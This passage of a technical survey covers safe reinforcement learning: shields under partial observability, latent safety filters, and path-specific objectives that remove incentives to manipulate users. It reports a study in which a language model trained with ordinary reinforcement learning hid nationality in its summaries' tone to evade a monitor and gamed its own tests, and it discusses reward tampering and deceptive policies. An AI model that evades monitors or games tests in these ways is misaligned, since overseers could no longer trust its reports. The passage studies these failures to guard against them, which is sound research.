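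Testing the monitor might not reveal the problem. The floor really is wet in 20% of runs, so the estimate is correct on average.

If the agent can observe the safety variables, a correct safety model predicts costs accurately whatever else the agent's policy depends on. If it can't, the prediction can be wrong when the policy depends on something correlated with those variables. Suppose a robot can't observe whether the floor is wet, which it is in 20% of runs. Driving fast on a wet floor has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.1. The robot drives fast only after a late parcel, to make up time, and does so in 28% of runs. The monitor predicts an expected cost of 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.056, which is within the budget, but the true expected cost is 0.12 because late parcels are more common when the floor is wet.

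### When a belief splits

Let u stand for the task-only variables and v for the safety variables. The belief stays a product if three things factor:

- the prior: b(u, v) = b₁(u) b₂(v)
- the transitions: P(u′, v′ | u, v, a) = P₁(u′ | u, a) P₂(v′ | v, a)
- the observations: O(z | u′, v′) = O₁(z | u′) O₂(z | v′)

Substituting these into the update gives

b′(u′, v′) ∝ [O₁(z | u′) Σ P₁(u′ | u, a) b₁(u)] × [O₂(z | v′) Σ P₂(v′ | v, a) b₂(v)]

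where the first sum runs over u and the second over v. Each bracket involves only one part of the state, so two separate monitors can do the calculation as long as both know the action.

If any of the three conditions fails, the product generally fails. The prior doesn't factor if overnight rain both wets the floor and delays the morning's delivery truck, because learning whether the truck is late then changes the probability that the floor is wet. In the parcel example, the transitions don't factor because the floor affects lateness. The closure procedure allows this because it only excludes influences *on* the safety variables.

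The observations can fail to factor even if neither part of the state influences the other. Suppose the floor is wet with probability 0.2 and, independently, an aisle is blocked with probability 0.5. The robot sees neither, and it earns a bonus only if the floor is dry and the aisle is clear. It gets no bonus with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Getting no bonus raises the probability of a wet floor to 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33 and the probability of a blocked aisle to 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. The probability of both is 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17, whereas multiplying the two separate probabilities would give 0.28. If the robot then checks the aisle, the probability of a wet floor drops back to 0.2 if the aisle is blocked and rises to 1 if it is clear.

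A reward signal is an observation. Even if a designer withholds rewards from the safety monitor, the agent still receives them and can act on what it learns from them.

The designer can extend the closure procedure. After finding the safety variables, the designer adds every observation or reward that depends on them, every other variable that helps determine those signals, and the parents of those variables, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the bonus example, this adds the aisle to the safety model. The designer can instead leave the signals out and assume the worst they could have revealed. For the parcels, that means always using 0.43, which is safe but stops the robot from driving fast even in the 72% of runs where the parcel is on time.

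Robots that map their surroundings have the same problem on a larger scale. *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (Lemberg and Indelman, 2025) considers a robot that must work out where objects are and what they are. Its image classifier may label the same object differently from different angles, so each reading depends on both the object's class and its position relative to the robot. As a result, the classes of all the objects depend on each other. With ten objects and five possible classes, there are 5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million combinations of classes.

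A common shortcut is to keep only the most likely combinations and rescale their probabilities. Lemberg and Indelman object that this makes the belief overconfident. For example, if the discarded combinations have a total probability of 0.1 and include every one in which an object is dangerous, the remaining belief gives a risk of 0. Because the classes are independent once the positions are known, their method can sample positions and then sum over the classes one object at a time. This takes 50 terms per sample in this example instead of 9.8 million. For a fixed sequence of actions, they can also calculate the probability of staying safe without discarding any combination.

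### Paying to look

An agent that can't see a safety variable may be able to check it, but checking takes time away from the task. Suppose the robot earns 10 for driving fast and 6 for driving slowly, and loses 1 for the time it spends inspecting the floor. After a late parcel, it isn't allowed to drive fast without inspecting first. If it inspects, it finds a dry floor with probability 0.57 and drives fast; otherwise it drives slowly. Its expected reward is 0.57 × 10 + 0.43 × 6 − 1 ≈ 7.3, which is more than the 6 it would earn by driving slowly without inspecting. If inspecting lost it 3 instead of 1, its expected reward would fall to about 5.3, and it would do better to skip the inspection and drive slowly.

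The agent needs both models to decide when to look. The safety model leaves out the reward lost by looking, so it gives the agent no reason not to look every time, while a task model without the speed restriction gives the agent no reason to look at all.

The robot also has no reason to look if it already meets the limit. Before any delivery, the probability of a wet floor is 0.2, and the limit allows the robot to drive fast. Looking first would lower its expected reward from 10 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2, so it drives fast without looking, and the floor is wet one time in five.

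In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) design shields that permit more actions as measurements come in. In one example, a train has to stop before a certain point, and its acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ to calculate the guaranteed deceleration. If the maximum braking command is 1 m/s² and the bounds are 0.6 and 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5 m/s², and a train moving at 20 m/s needs 20² / (2 × 0.5) = 400 meters to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, it needs only about 235 meters and can brake later.

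The shield stays safe without assuming that a measurement will arrive at any particular time. But the lower bound on θ comes from comparing measurements at different commanded accelerations, so the bound can't improve if the train always gives the same command. Feng and colleagues let the agent learn how to use its measurements and its allowance for statistical error, so it also learns how to gather safety information.

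### Shields based on what is possible

Finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, even with a complete model. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, avoid much of the difficulty by requiring harm to have a probability of exactly zero. Their shield then doesn't need the belief, only its support, which is the set of states with a probability above zero. After action a and observation z, the new support contains every state that

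1. the agent could have reached from some state in the old support by taking a, and
2. could have produced z.

A support is winning if some policy starting from it reaches the goal with probability 1 and never enters a forbidden state. The winning region is the set of winning supports, and the shield permits an action only if every support it could lead to is winning. Carr and colleagues compute the region with the method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which points out that the region doesn't depend on transition probabilities or rewards.

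In the parcel example, the support is {wet, dry} whether the parcel is late or on time, so the shield forbids fast driving in both cases unless the robot looks. A shield that ignores an observation works with a support that is too large, which makes it more cautious but not less safe. This is an advantage over a probability estimate, which can be too low when the monitor ignores something. But the shield also blocks an action with a one-in-a-million risk.

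Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid problems with hidden information, such as a maze where the agent doesn't know its starting position and sees only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. The table gives the average number of violations for one learning algorithm over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
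|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving an unshielded agent the current support did not make it safe, because the support summarizes what has happened and doesn't predict what an action will do. The shield often helped with the task as well. In the maze, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it.

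The shield helped much less in a game where the agent has to reach a door while a faster robot hunts it. The agent sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked two directions and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the robot might be. Even with the shield, which keeps the agent out of dead ends but doesn't lead it to the goal, a random policy reached the door only 8% of the time, compared with 1% without it.

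These guarantees require the right list of possible transitions, but no probabilities. If the only aim is to avoid harm, the list may include transitions that can't happen. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the list must be exact, since an imaginary transition could make an unreachable goal look reachable. A missing transition invalidates both guarantees. For example, if the model leaves out the possibility that a dry floor gets wet, the agent removes "wet" from the support after seeing a dry floor once, and doesn't restore it unless an observation contradicts the model.

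#### Dividing the shield into parts

The number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of states. A maze with 37 states has up to 2³⁷ − 1 supports, or about 137 billion. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore builds several smaller shields, for example one for each quarter of a map, or one for fuel and one for collisions. The agent may take an action only if every shield permits it.

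Each small shield tracks its own support, but all of them receive the same full history of actions and observations, so only the model is divided. On a maze with 101 states, dividing the model reduced the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. On a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield exceeded the time limit, while computing the smaller ones took about 27 minutes in total.

The theorem on avoiding harm proves that no permitted sequence of actions enters a forbidden state, but not that a permitted action always exists. If the fuel shield permits only the road back to the filling station and the collision shield blocks that road, the agent has no permitted action.

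### Cameras that can't see heat

In the examples so far, the designer knows which variable the agent can't see. A robot that learns its own description of the world from camera images may lack that variable entirely. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem in robots that use a latent world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how these numbers will change when the robot acts. A classifier labels latent states as safe or unsafe, and a latent safety filter, a kind of shield, overrides actions that seem likely to lead to unsafe states.

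Kim and colleagues describe two ways for this to fail. With an estimation gap, the robot can't tell whether it is violating the safety limit now. With a prediction gap, it can recognize a violation once it happens but can't see it coming. (A network can also discard safety information that its sensors did capture, which is a separate problem.)

In the experiment on the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials with an infrared camera but failed in 85% of trials with only a color camera.

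Accuracy alone would have made the color camera look better than it was. A classifier using its images labeled 87% of cases correctly, compared with 97% for infrared. But most cases were safe, so a classifier could score well while missing many of the unsafe ones. When safe and unsafe cases counted equally, the color camera's score fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes, which they estimated at 22% for color and 80% for infrared.

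The remedy is to use the infrared camera only in training. The network receives color images but is trained to predict both color and infrared ones, which pushes it to learn how actions affect temperature. With the resulting filter and only a color camera, the agent lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

However, this training can't add temperature information that a color image doesn't contain. The new network's images removed only 15% of the uncertainty, no more than before. The filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't determine when to lift it and often did so far too early. That is acceptable when lifting the pan is harmless, but it could be a problem if stopping early ruined the task or was itself dangerous.

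In the experiment on the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Color images show a spill clearly once it happens, but they don't show what is in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only color images gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

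Kim and colleagues adjusted the filter's threshold without changing the model. They used the 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the filter would miss about 12% of such cases. The filter then had to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of at least 0.02 for the color-only model and at least 0.24 for the model with touch.

| Bottle | Color only: robot poured | Color and touch: robot poured |
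|---|---|---|
| Full (pouring is a violation) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (pouring is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for full bottles, but the color-only filter did so by blocking nearly everything, since it couldn't tell the two kinds of bottle apart. Calibration can make an overconfident filter cautious, but the robot needs another sensor to recognize when it can pour safely. The 12% also depends on future runs resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

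### How much history to keep

An agent that can't see the full state can compensate by remembering what it has seen, but a complete history keeps growing. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, keep only the last l actions and the last l + 1 observations and treat this window as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP. A policy that stays within the budget in this simplified problem may exceed it in the real one. If each step's reward and cost are between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the expected total reward and cost of any policy that uses only the window each differ between the two problems by at most

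2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

where κ measures how quickly old information stops mattering. To be safe, the designer subtracts this amount from the budget.

With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, a window of 11 steps brings the error below 0.1. With only two actions and two possible observations, there are 2²³ ≈ 8.4 million full windows of that length. With κ = 0.1, the window has to be 73 steps long. These are worst-case figures, so a shorter window may be enough in practice. Zaccaria and colleagues also give a learning algorithm and bound its average violation and lost reward, provided that some policy stays below the budget by a sufficient margin.

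The bound assumes that any two beliefs get closer by at least a factor of 1 − κ whenever the agent takes the same action and sees the same thing. This assumption fails for some hidden facts. Suppose the floor stays wet or dry for the whole run, and the robot passes a warning sign at the start but gets no further evidence. The sign matters just as much 100 steps later, but by then it has dropped out of the window. A designer who foresees this can add one yes-or-no variable that records whether the robot has seen the sign.

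A limit on the probability of any harm during a run needs a similar variable. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses a variable that records whether the run has been safe so far, the same technique used earlier to turn a probability limit into a budget. This technique works only if the agent can tell whether harm has already happened.

Occasionally the agent doesn't need to observe the hazard. In *Safe Mission Planning under Dynamical Uncertainties*, Lu and Kamgarpour (2020) plan a route for a rescue robot in a building where a fire is spreading. On a 10-by-10 grid, the fire has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible configurations, far too many to include in the state. But the robot doesn't affect how the fire spreads, so they simulate the fire from its known starting point and estimate how likely each cell is to be safe at each time. The planning state then contains only the robot's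 position, its progress on the mission and whether it has stayed safe so far. However, the plan ignores what the robot sees on the way, so the robot doesn't change course if the fire spreads unusually fast.

### Costs that the agent doesn't see

If the agent learns from measured costs, the costs that go unmeasured can let it exceed its budget. For example, if a sensor misses half of all spills at random, an agent that keeps the measured average at 0.1 spills per run actually causes an average of 0.2.

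The problem is worse if some harms are easier to miss than others. Suppose one route earns a reward of 1 and causes 0.1 spills per run, all of which the sensor detects. Another earns 2 and causes 0.5 spills per run, but the sensor detects only a tenth of them. The sensor therefore records 0.1 spills per run on the first route and 0.05 on the second. Both meet a limit of 0.1, so the agent chooses the second route for its higher reward and causes five times as many spills.

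#### Labels for whole runs

Sometimes nobody can assign a cost to each step, but a person can watch a run and say whether it was safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) trains agents from such labels. "Non-Markovian" means that safety depends on the history as well as the present state and action. In one task, a simulated car must not spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safety zone. Being outside is acceptable if the car has just left the zone, but not if it was already outside for three of the last 19 steps.

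Adding this history to the safety state by hand would make the state space much larger, because twenty yes-or-no records have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. A limit on the total number of steps outside would need only a counter, but here the agent must also track which steps are about to drop out of the window.

Low and Kumar instead train a recurrent neural network to update a summary of the run at each step. The network also estimates a probability of safety at each step, and the product of these estimates is the probability that the whole run is safe. The agent observes both the state and the summary, and learns to earn reward while keeping at least 90% of its runs safe.

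To make the constraint easier to optimize, the method replaces the average probability of safety with a stricter measure based on the average logarithm of that probability. Suppose 95% of runs have a predicted safety of 1 and the other 5% have 0.001. The average is 0.95, which meets a 90% target, but the stricter measure is exp(0.05 × ln 0.001) ≈ 0.71, which doesn't. The stricter measure helped, since a version that used the plain average missed the 90% target on all the simulated robot tasks shown in the main results. Hiding the summary from the agent also made the agent less safe on three tasks, although it still did reasonably well on most.

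A program generated the labels from about 400,000 runs per task by an agent with no safety constraint. That is fine in a simulator, but in the real world someone would first have to allow the unsafe runs that AlwaysSafe and shields try to prevent.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) reduces the number of labels by choosing the runs for which the network's estimates are least certain. It also converts the estimates into an ordinary cost. If the estimated probability that a run is still acceptable drops from 0.98 to 0.49 in one step, that step's cost is −ln(0.49/0.98) ≈ 0.69. To keep 90% of runs acceptable, the budget is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. Any method for constrained MDPs can then use these costs and this budget.

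In testing, a run was acceptable if its true total cost was at most 25, but the agent never saw the cost or this threshold. The agent used about 2,700 to 5,800 labeled runs per task, and its average cost on the eight tasks in the main results ranged from about 11 to 24. A simpler method with the same information used 6,000 or 12,000 labeled runs per task, and its average cost exceeded 25 on five of the eight tasks. These averages don't show how many individual runs were acceptable. On one task the agent's average was 24.1, so a substantial share of its runs could have exceeded 25.

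TraCeS assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again. This is true of a broken vase or a total that can only go up, but not of the user who lets the robot open a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. Someone labeling that run would mark it unacceptable halfway through and acceptable at the end. The network can't represent this change because its estimate of how likely a run is to be acceptable can only fall.

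## Removing the incentive to use a sensitive part of the state

Learning costs from labeled runs still requires a person who can recognize harm after watching it, and for some variables nobody can. The designers of a news site may know that its recommendations affect users' political views, but they can't write a cost for those views without deciding which views people ought to hold. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) leaves such variables without a cost and trains the agent so that it gains nothing by changing them.

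### Delicate and robust variables

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state into a robust part s and a delicate part z, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political views, for example, may have no defensible ranking. In other cases, the law is an obstacle because an agent that deliberately moves a share price may be manipulating the market, even if its designers know exactly which price they want. A reward can also be impossible to enforce. If z is the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites it can delete the penalty for doing so.

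The method also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

### Which variables the agent has a reason to control

An agent can have an incentive to change the delicate variables even if the reward leaves them out. Suppose the site rewards its agent only for clicks. If users with stronger political views click more predictably, the agent can get more reward by strengthening users' views.

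A causal influence diagram makes such routes visible. It has a node for each variable, action and reward, and an arrow wherever one directly influences another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one over a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as it would have been under some other action] ≠ E[U]

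where U is the total reward and everything not caused by X stays the same. In other words, part of what the agent earns comes from its effect on X. A diagram allows this incentive only if it contains a directed path from an action through X to a reward. On the news site, the path runs from the posts shown to the user's views to the clicks. In the six-state example, the reward depends on y but no action affects y, so the agent uses y without any incentive to control it.

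Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proves the criterion in both directions. If there is no such path, either the action doesn't affect X or X doesn't affect the reward, so resetting X doesn't change the reward. If there is a path, one can construct a problem in which each variable on it copies the one before. Action 1 then earns a reward of 1, and resetting X to its value under action 0 lowers the reward to 0. A diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

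The conclusion depends on the diagram being right, and a designer who forgets the arrow from views to clicks will find no incentive. The answer can also depend on what the designer counts as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learning program with two time steps. If the diagram shows an agent that maximizes reward, the next state is on a path to the reward. If it shows only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest Q-value, the next state is not on the path. The program behaves the same way in both cases, so the missing incentive in the second diagram is not evidence of safety.

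### Scoring actions as if the delicate part followed a default

The path-specific objective removes the arrows that lead from the agent's actions to the delicate variables, including those that go through the robust variables. Each action a gets the score

score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z(ā))]

where π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z(ā) contains the values the delicate variables would have taken after a default action ā. The real action still affects the real delicate variables, but those effects no longer count toward its score.

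Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, run ends | Reward 1, run ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, run ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. When the person's position is the delicate variable, scoring holds it fixed at "on the path". The short way then scores 0, even after barging, because the score is calculated as if the person were still there. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

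If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent's next decision starts from the new position, and the short way scores 10. So the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time. It then earned 1.43 on average, because it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way. In this simple world, the right reward is also known, and it includes a penalty of 11 for barging. Under that reward, the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent gets 1, and the error-prone version gets 0.9. The difference between 1.43 and 0.9 corresponds to about one accidental barge in every twenty runs.

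Unlike an agent with an impact penalty, the path-specific agent isn't trying to keep the person dry. As Carey points out, penalizing an agent for changing a variable gives it an incentive to hold that variable near its baseline. A site's operators may want that incentive if outside propagandists are radicalizing users and they want the recommender to counteract this. If the worry is that the recommender itself will manipulate users, removing its incentive to do so leaves them free to change their minds for other reasons.

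### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the delicate values used in the score.

| Default | Delicate values used | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would follow from a trusted policy | A simulator of the whole system |
| State baseline | Those given by a rule for natural change | Knowledge of how the variables usually change |
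| Fixed state | The present values | A record of those values, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. The difference matters when the delicate variable changes by itself. Suppose the person is about to step off the path whatever the agent does, after which the short way gives a reward of 10. With a fixed state, the agent assumes that the path will stay blocked and takes the long way for a reward of 1. With a policy baseline in which the agent stands still, the simulator predicts that the path will clear. Trying the short way twice then scores 10, because the first attempt does nothing and the second succeeds.

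A state baseline can be wrong in the other direction. If its rule is that people always move aside after one step, and this person never does, the agent will keep trying the short route forever. It fails at the task but still has no incentive to push anyone.

The designer's default for the delicate state must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. If the score uses the delicate values that the action actually produces, the action can again affect the score through the delicate state, and the agent has the same incentive to use that state as an ordinary agent.

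### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommended articles and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. This selection rewards a recommender for having made its users predictable, even if each recommendation is chosen only to get the next click.

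User preferences were the delicate state. Loyalty counted as robust because a site may fairly win it by giving good service. The path-specific versions changed only the score used for selection, calculating it with default preferences instead of the real ones. The policy baseline used preferences simulated under random recommendations.

Over 100 repetitions, all three defaults reduced the drift in preferences by the end of training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same with the method as without it, loyalty changed just as much, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it led to more drift because it made the recommenders more accurate.

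But preferences still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. In this simulation, people come to like whatever they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topic more often. Removing the incentive therefore can't stop the drift that accurate recommendations cause.

### When unmotivated effects do harm

The simulated site fails the stability assumption, and a small change to the barging example shows how much harm can result. The change adds a fourth action, a wide detour that gives a reward of 1.1, ends the run, and knocks the person into the river with probability 0.5. The path-specific score excludes what happens to the person, so the agent prefers the detour to the long way, which gives a reward of 1. With the penalty of 11 included, the detour's expected value is 1.1 − 0.5 × 11 = −4.4. The agent has no incentive either to push the person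 or to avoid pushing them, so it accepts a large expected harm for a gain of 0.1.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove, though an example can disprove it. They think it is reasonable to assume stability for systems that can be isolated, such as the program that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The second case is less convincing. Pressures from many directions may cancel out, but one recommender can push millions of users the same way without aiming to. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely, and that repeated exposure to certain content can lead to extreme opinions.

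#### Swords, maces and correlated variables

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Control Incentives* that the method can fail to remove even the manipulation it targets. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may overrate that weapon and buy it. The designers therefore treat the player's ranking of weapons as delicate and score each match as if the ranking hadn't changed.

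Suppose a longsword sells for $5 and an equally good mace for $20, and the player learns how to use an opponent's weapon by watching that opponent.

| | Skill learned | Ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent with longsword | Longsword | Equal | $5 |
| Opponent with mace | Mace | Mace higher | $20 |
| Mace match as scored | Mace | Equal | Unknown |

The last row never occurs in the data, because the match that teaches a player the mace also changes the ranking. If the model assumes that purchases follow the ranking, it predicts $5 there, and the agent gains nothing from the mace. If it assumes that purchases follow skill, it predicts $20, and the agent chooses the mace just as it would have without the method. Both assumptions fit all the games in the data. If a few players do match the last row, they may be unusual, such as an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger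 and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose every player's opponents using predictions based on those few players.

In the comments on the post, the researchers who had proposed the construction agreed that an agent may still influence a variable without a control incentive, especially when the variable is correlated with the reward. They narrowed their claim to the agent's instrumental goals and added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name to clarify this. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater than ordinary side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The narrower claim doesn't resolve this objection, and Farquhar and colleagues later listed such incentivized side effects as an important open problem.

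A good simulator would solve part of the problem by letting designers set skill and ranking separately. They could then find out what a player with mace skills and an unchanged ranking would buy. But that player may really spend $20. The agent would then have a reason to choose the mace that doesn't depend on changing the player's ranking, and choosing it would still distort that ranking.

The designers could respond by making skill delicate too. A commenter on the post notes that each additional variable treated as delicate further weakens the agent's ability to increase purchases. If the designers treat enough variables this way, the site might as well choose opponents at random. They cannot determine where to stop from a diagram, because deciding what is delicate is partly an ethical decision.

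Removing the incentive does help when the benefit of manipulation comes only later. The same commenter supposes that users follow a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and a first link to a panda post with probability 0.4, but that anyone who follows one panda link will follow every later one. With five links in a row, cats bring 0.5 + 0.25 + … ≈ 0.97 expected clicks and pandas bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. If the score excludes the effect of the change in taste, pandas bring only 0.4 + 0.16 + … ≈ 0.66, and the agent shows cats.

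### Effects that no experiment can measure

Even with unlimited data from real users, a designer generally can't measure a path-specific score that extends beyond one step, because some robust variables affect the reward both directly and through the delicate state. The score requires such a variable to have its real value on one route and its default value on the other, but in any actual run it has only one value.

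Suppose a site shows a new user either article A or the default article B. Half of users would read A if shown it, and half would read B if shown it. Reading either article changes the user's opinion, and a user subscribes if they read the article shown and their opinion has changed. Half of the users shown A therefore subscribe.

The path-specific score of A counts a subscription only if the user reads A and would also have read B, because the score uses the opinion that B would have produced. If the same people read both articles, the score is 0.5. If A appeals to exactly the people who would skip B, the score is 0. Trials that show each user only one article give the same results in both cases, with half of each group reading the article they are shown.

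In a simulator, the designer can rerun the same user with the same random events and see both outcomes. For real users, the designer has to add assumptions. Carey cites work showing that, under one natural set of assumptions, a site can use gradual shifts in users' behavior over long sequences to infer what they would have clicked. The site must also estimate a user's original opinions, which is difficult from past clicks alone.

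An inaccurate default doesn't restore the path if it doesn't depend on the action, so its errors mostly make the agent worse at its task. The worrying exception is the game with the mace, where the default ranking was correct but the learned model used skill as a stand-in for the real ranking.

### Reward tampering as a special case

An agent tampers with its reward when it changes the mechanism that computes the reward instead of doing the task. Suppose a cleaning robot has ten steps, can clean one room per step, and earns 1 for each room. It can also spend one step rewriting its reward program to give 100 per step. Cleaning for all ten steps earns 10, while tampering first earns 9 × 100 = 900. If the robot instead scores every plan with its current program, a plan that includes tampering scores at most 9 because it leaves time for only nine rooms, so the robot cleans all ten.

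This remedy, called current-reward-function optimization, is a path-specific objective in which the reward program is the delicate part and a fixed state is the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals have the same form.

| Proposal | Delicate part | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward functions | Reward program | Policy baseline |
| Decoupled approval | Reward mechanism | Policy baseline, using a different sample from the agent's own policy |
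| Frozen preference model | User's preferences | Fixed state |

Comparing these proposals shows that each one depends on its delicate part of the state being stable, an assumption their proponents hadn't acknowledged. Stability is more plausible for a reward program on a separate computer than for a person's preferences.

An early version of the idea, in Taylor's (2016) *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*, shows what can go wrong when the default comes from the agent's own behavior. The example is an agent with a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If somebody does, the agent gets 10 for having shut down immediately and 0 for making paperclips. Making 10 paperclips causes a person to press the button, while shutting down immediately doesn't. The agent could also press the button itself or destroy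 it, but both score lower.

The agent has to ignore its effect on the button, so it treats the probability p of a press as given. Shutting down is then worth 10p and making paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). But p has to match how the agent behaves, and the only consistent solution is to do each half the time, with p = 0.5. The agent never tampers with the button. It expects a utility of 5 but always gets 0, because it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when somebody does. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by requiring that the default not depend on the policy being trained.

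### Tests against shields and on language models

Cutting a path removes good influence along with bad. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested such a cut in two small games. In one, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. An opponent sees only whether the defender defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 if it escapes attack, plus 1 if its action suits its type. Always defending deceives the opponent when the defender is weak and earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. An honest defender retreats when weak and averages 2.8. The agent learned the honest policy when the path through the opponent's decision was removed.

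In the other game, the agent knows a hidden number and earns reward only when it influences another player's guess. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because its only route to reward had been removed. A shield that tested each new policy for deception and kept the last honest one found the best honest policy in both games. So a shield is the better choice where designers can define the harm precisely enough to test for it. Sahbane and colleagues could do this in games with a handful of situations, but nobody has a comparable test for a harmful change in political views.

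#### Short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut far more paths and need no list of delicate variables. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains the agent to maximize only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent has an incentive to control the current step's state, reward and approval, but none over later states or rewards. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent learns only those long-term plans that the overseer expects to work.

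They tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, in two-step tasks. In one, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a narrow gap between income and expenses favorably for a Welsh applicant, but as a concern for an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor rarely flagged this. Switching the nationality labels sharply reduced the model's accuracy, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the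 labels made no difference.

In a second task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced easy tests and poor programs that passed them. Training with MONA produced programs that scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate, better set.

The source of the approval matters as much as the default does in a path-specific objective. When the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and scoring the result, the hidden signals came back. The barging example shows why this happens. Barging earns 0 immediately, so a short-sighted agent will choose it only if it earns approval. A person who dislikes barging won't approve, but if approval is the reward a frozen agent would go on to earn, barging gets 10 and the incentive returns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a spectrum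 between these cases, where the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also doesn't stop harm that takes a single step, such as flattering the user in one reply or misleading the overseer about the current action. An agent trained this way also won't discover excellent plans that its overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit for the systems of 2025, and presented the method as preparation for much more capable ones.

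#### Limiting the drift itself

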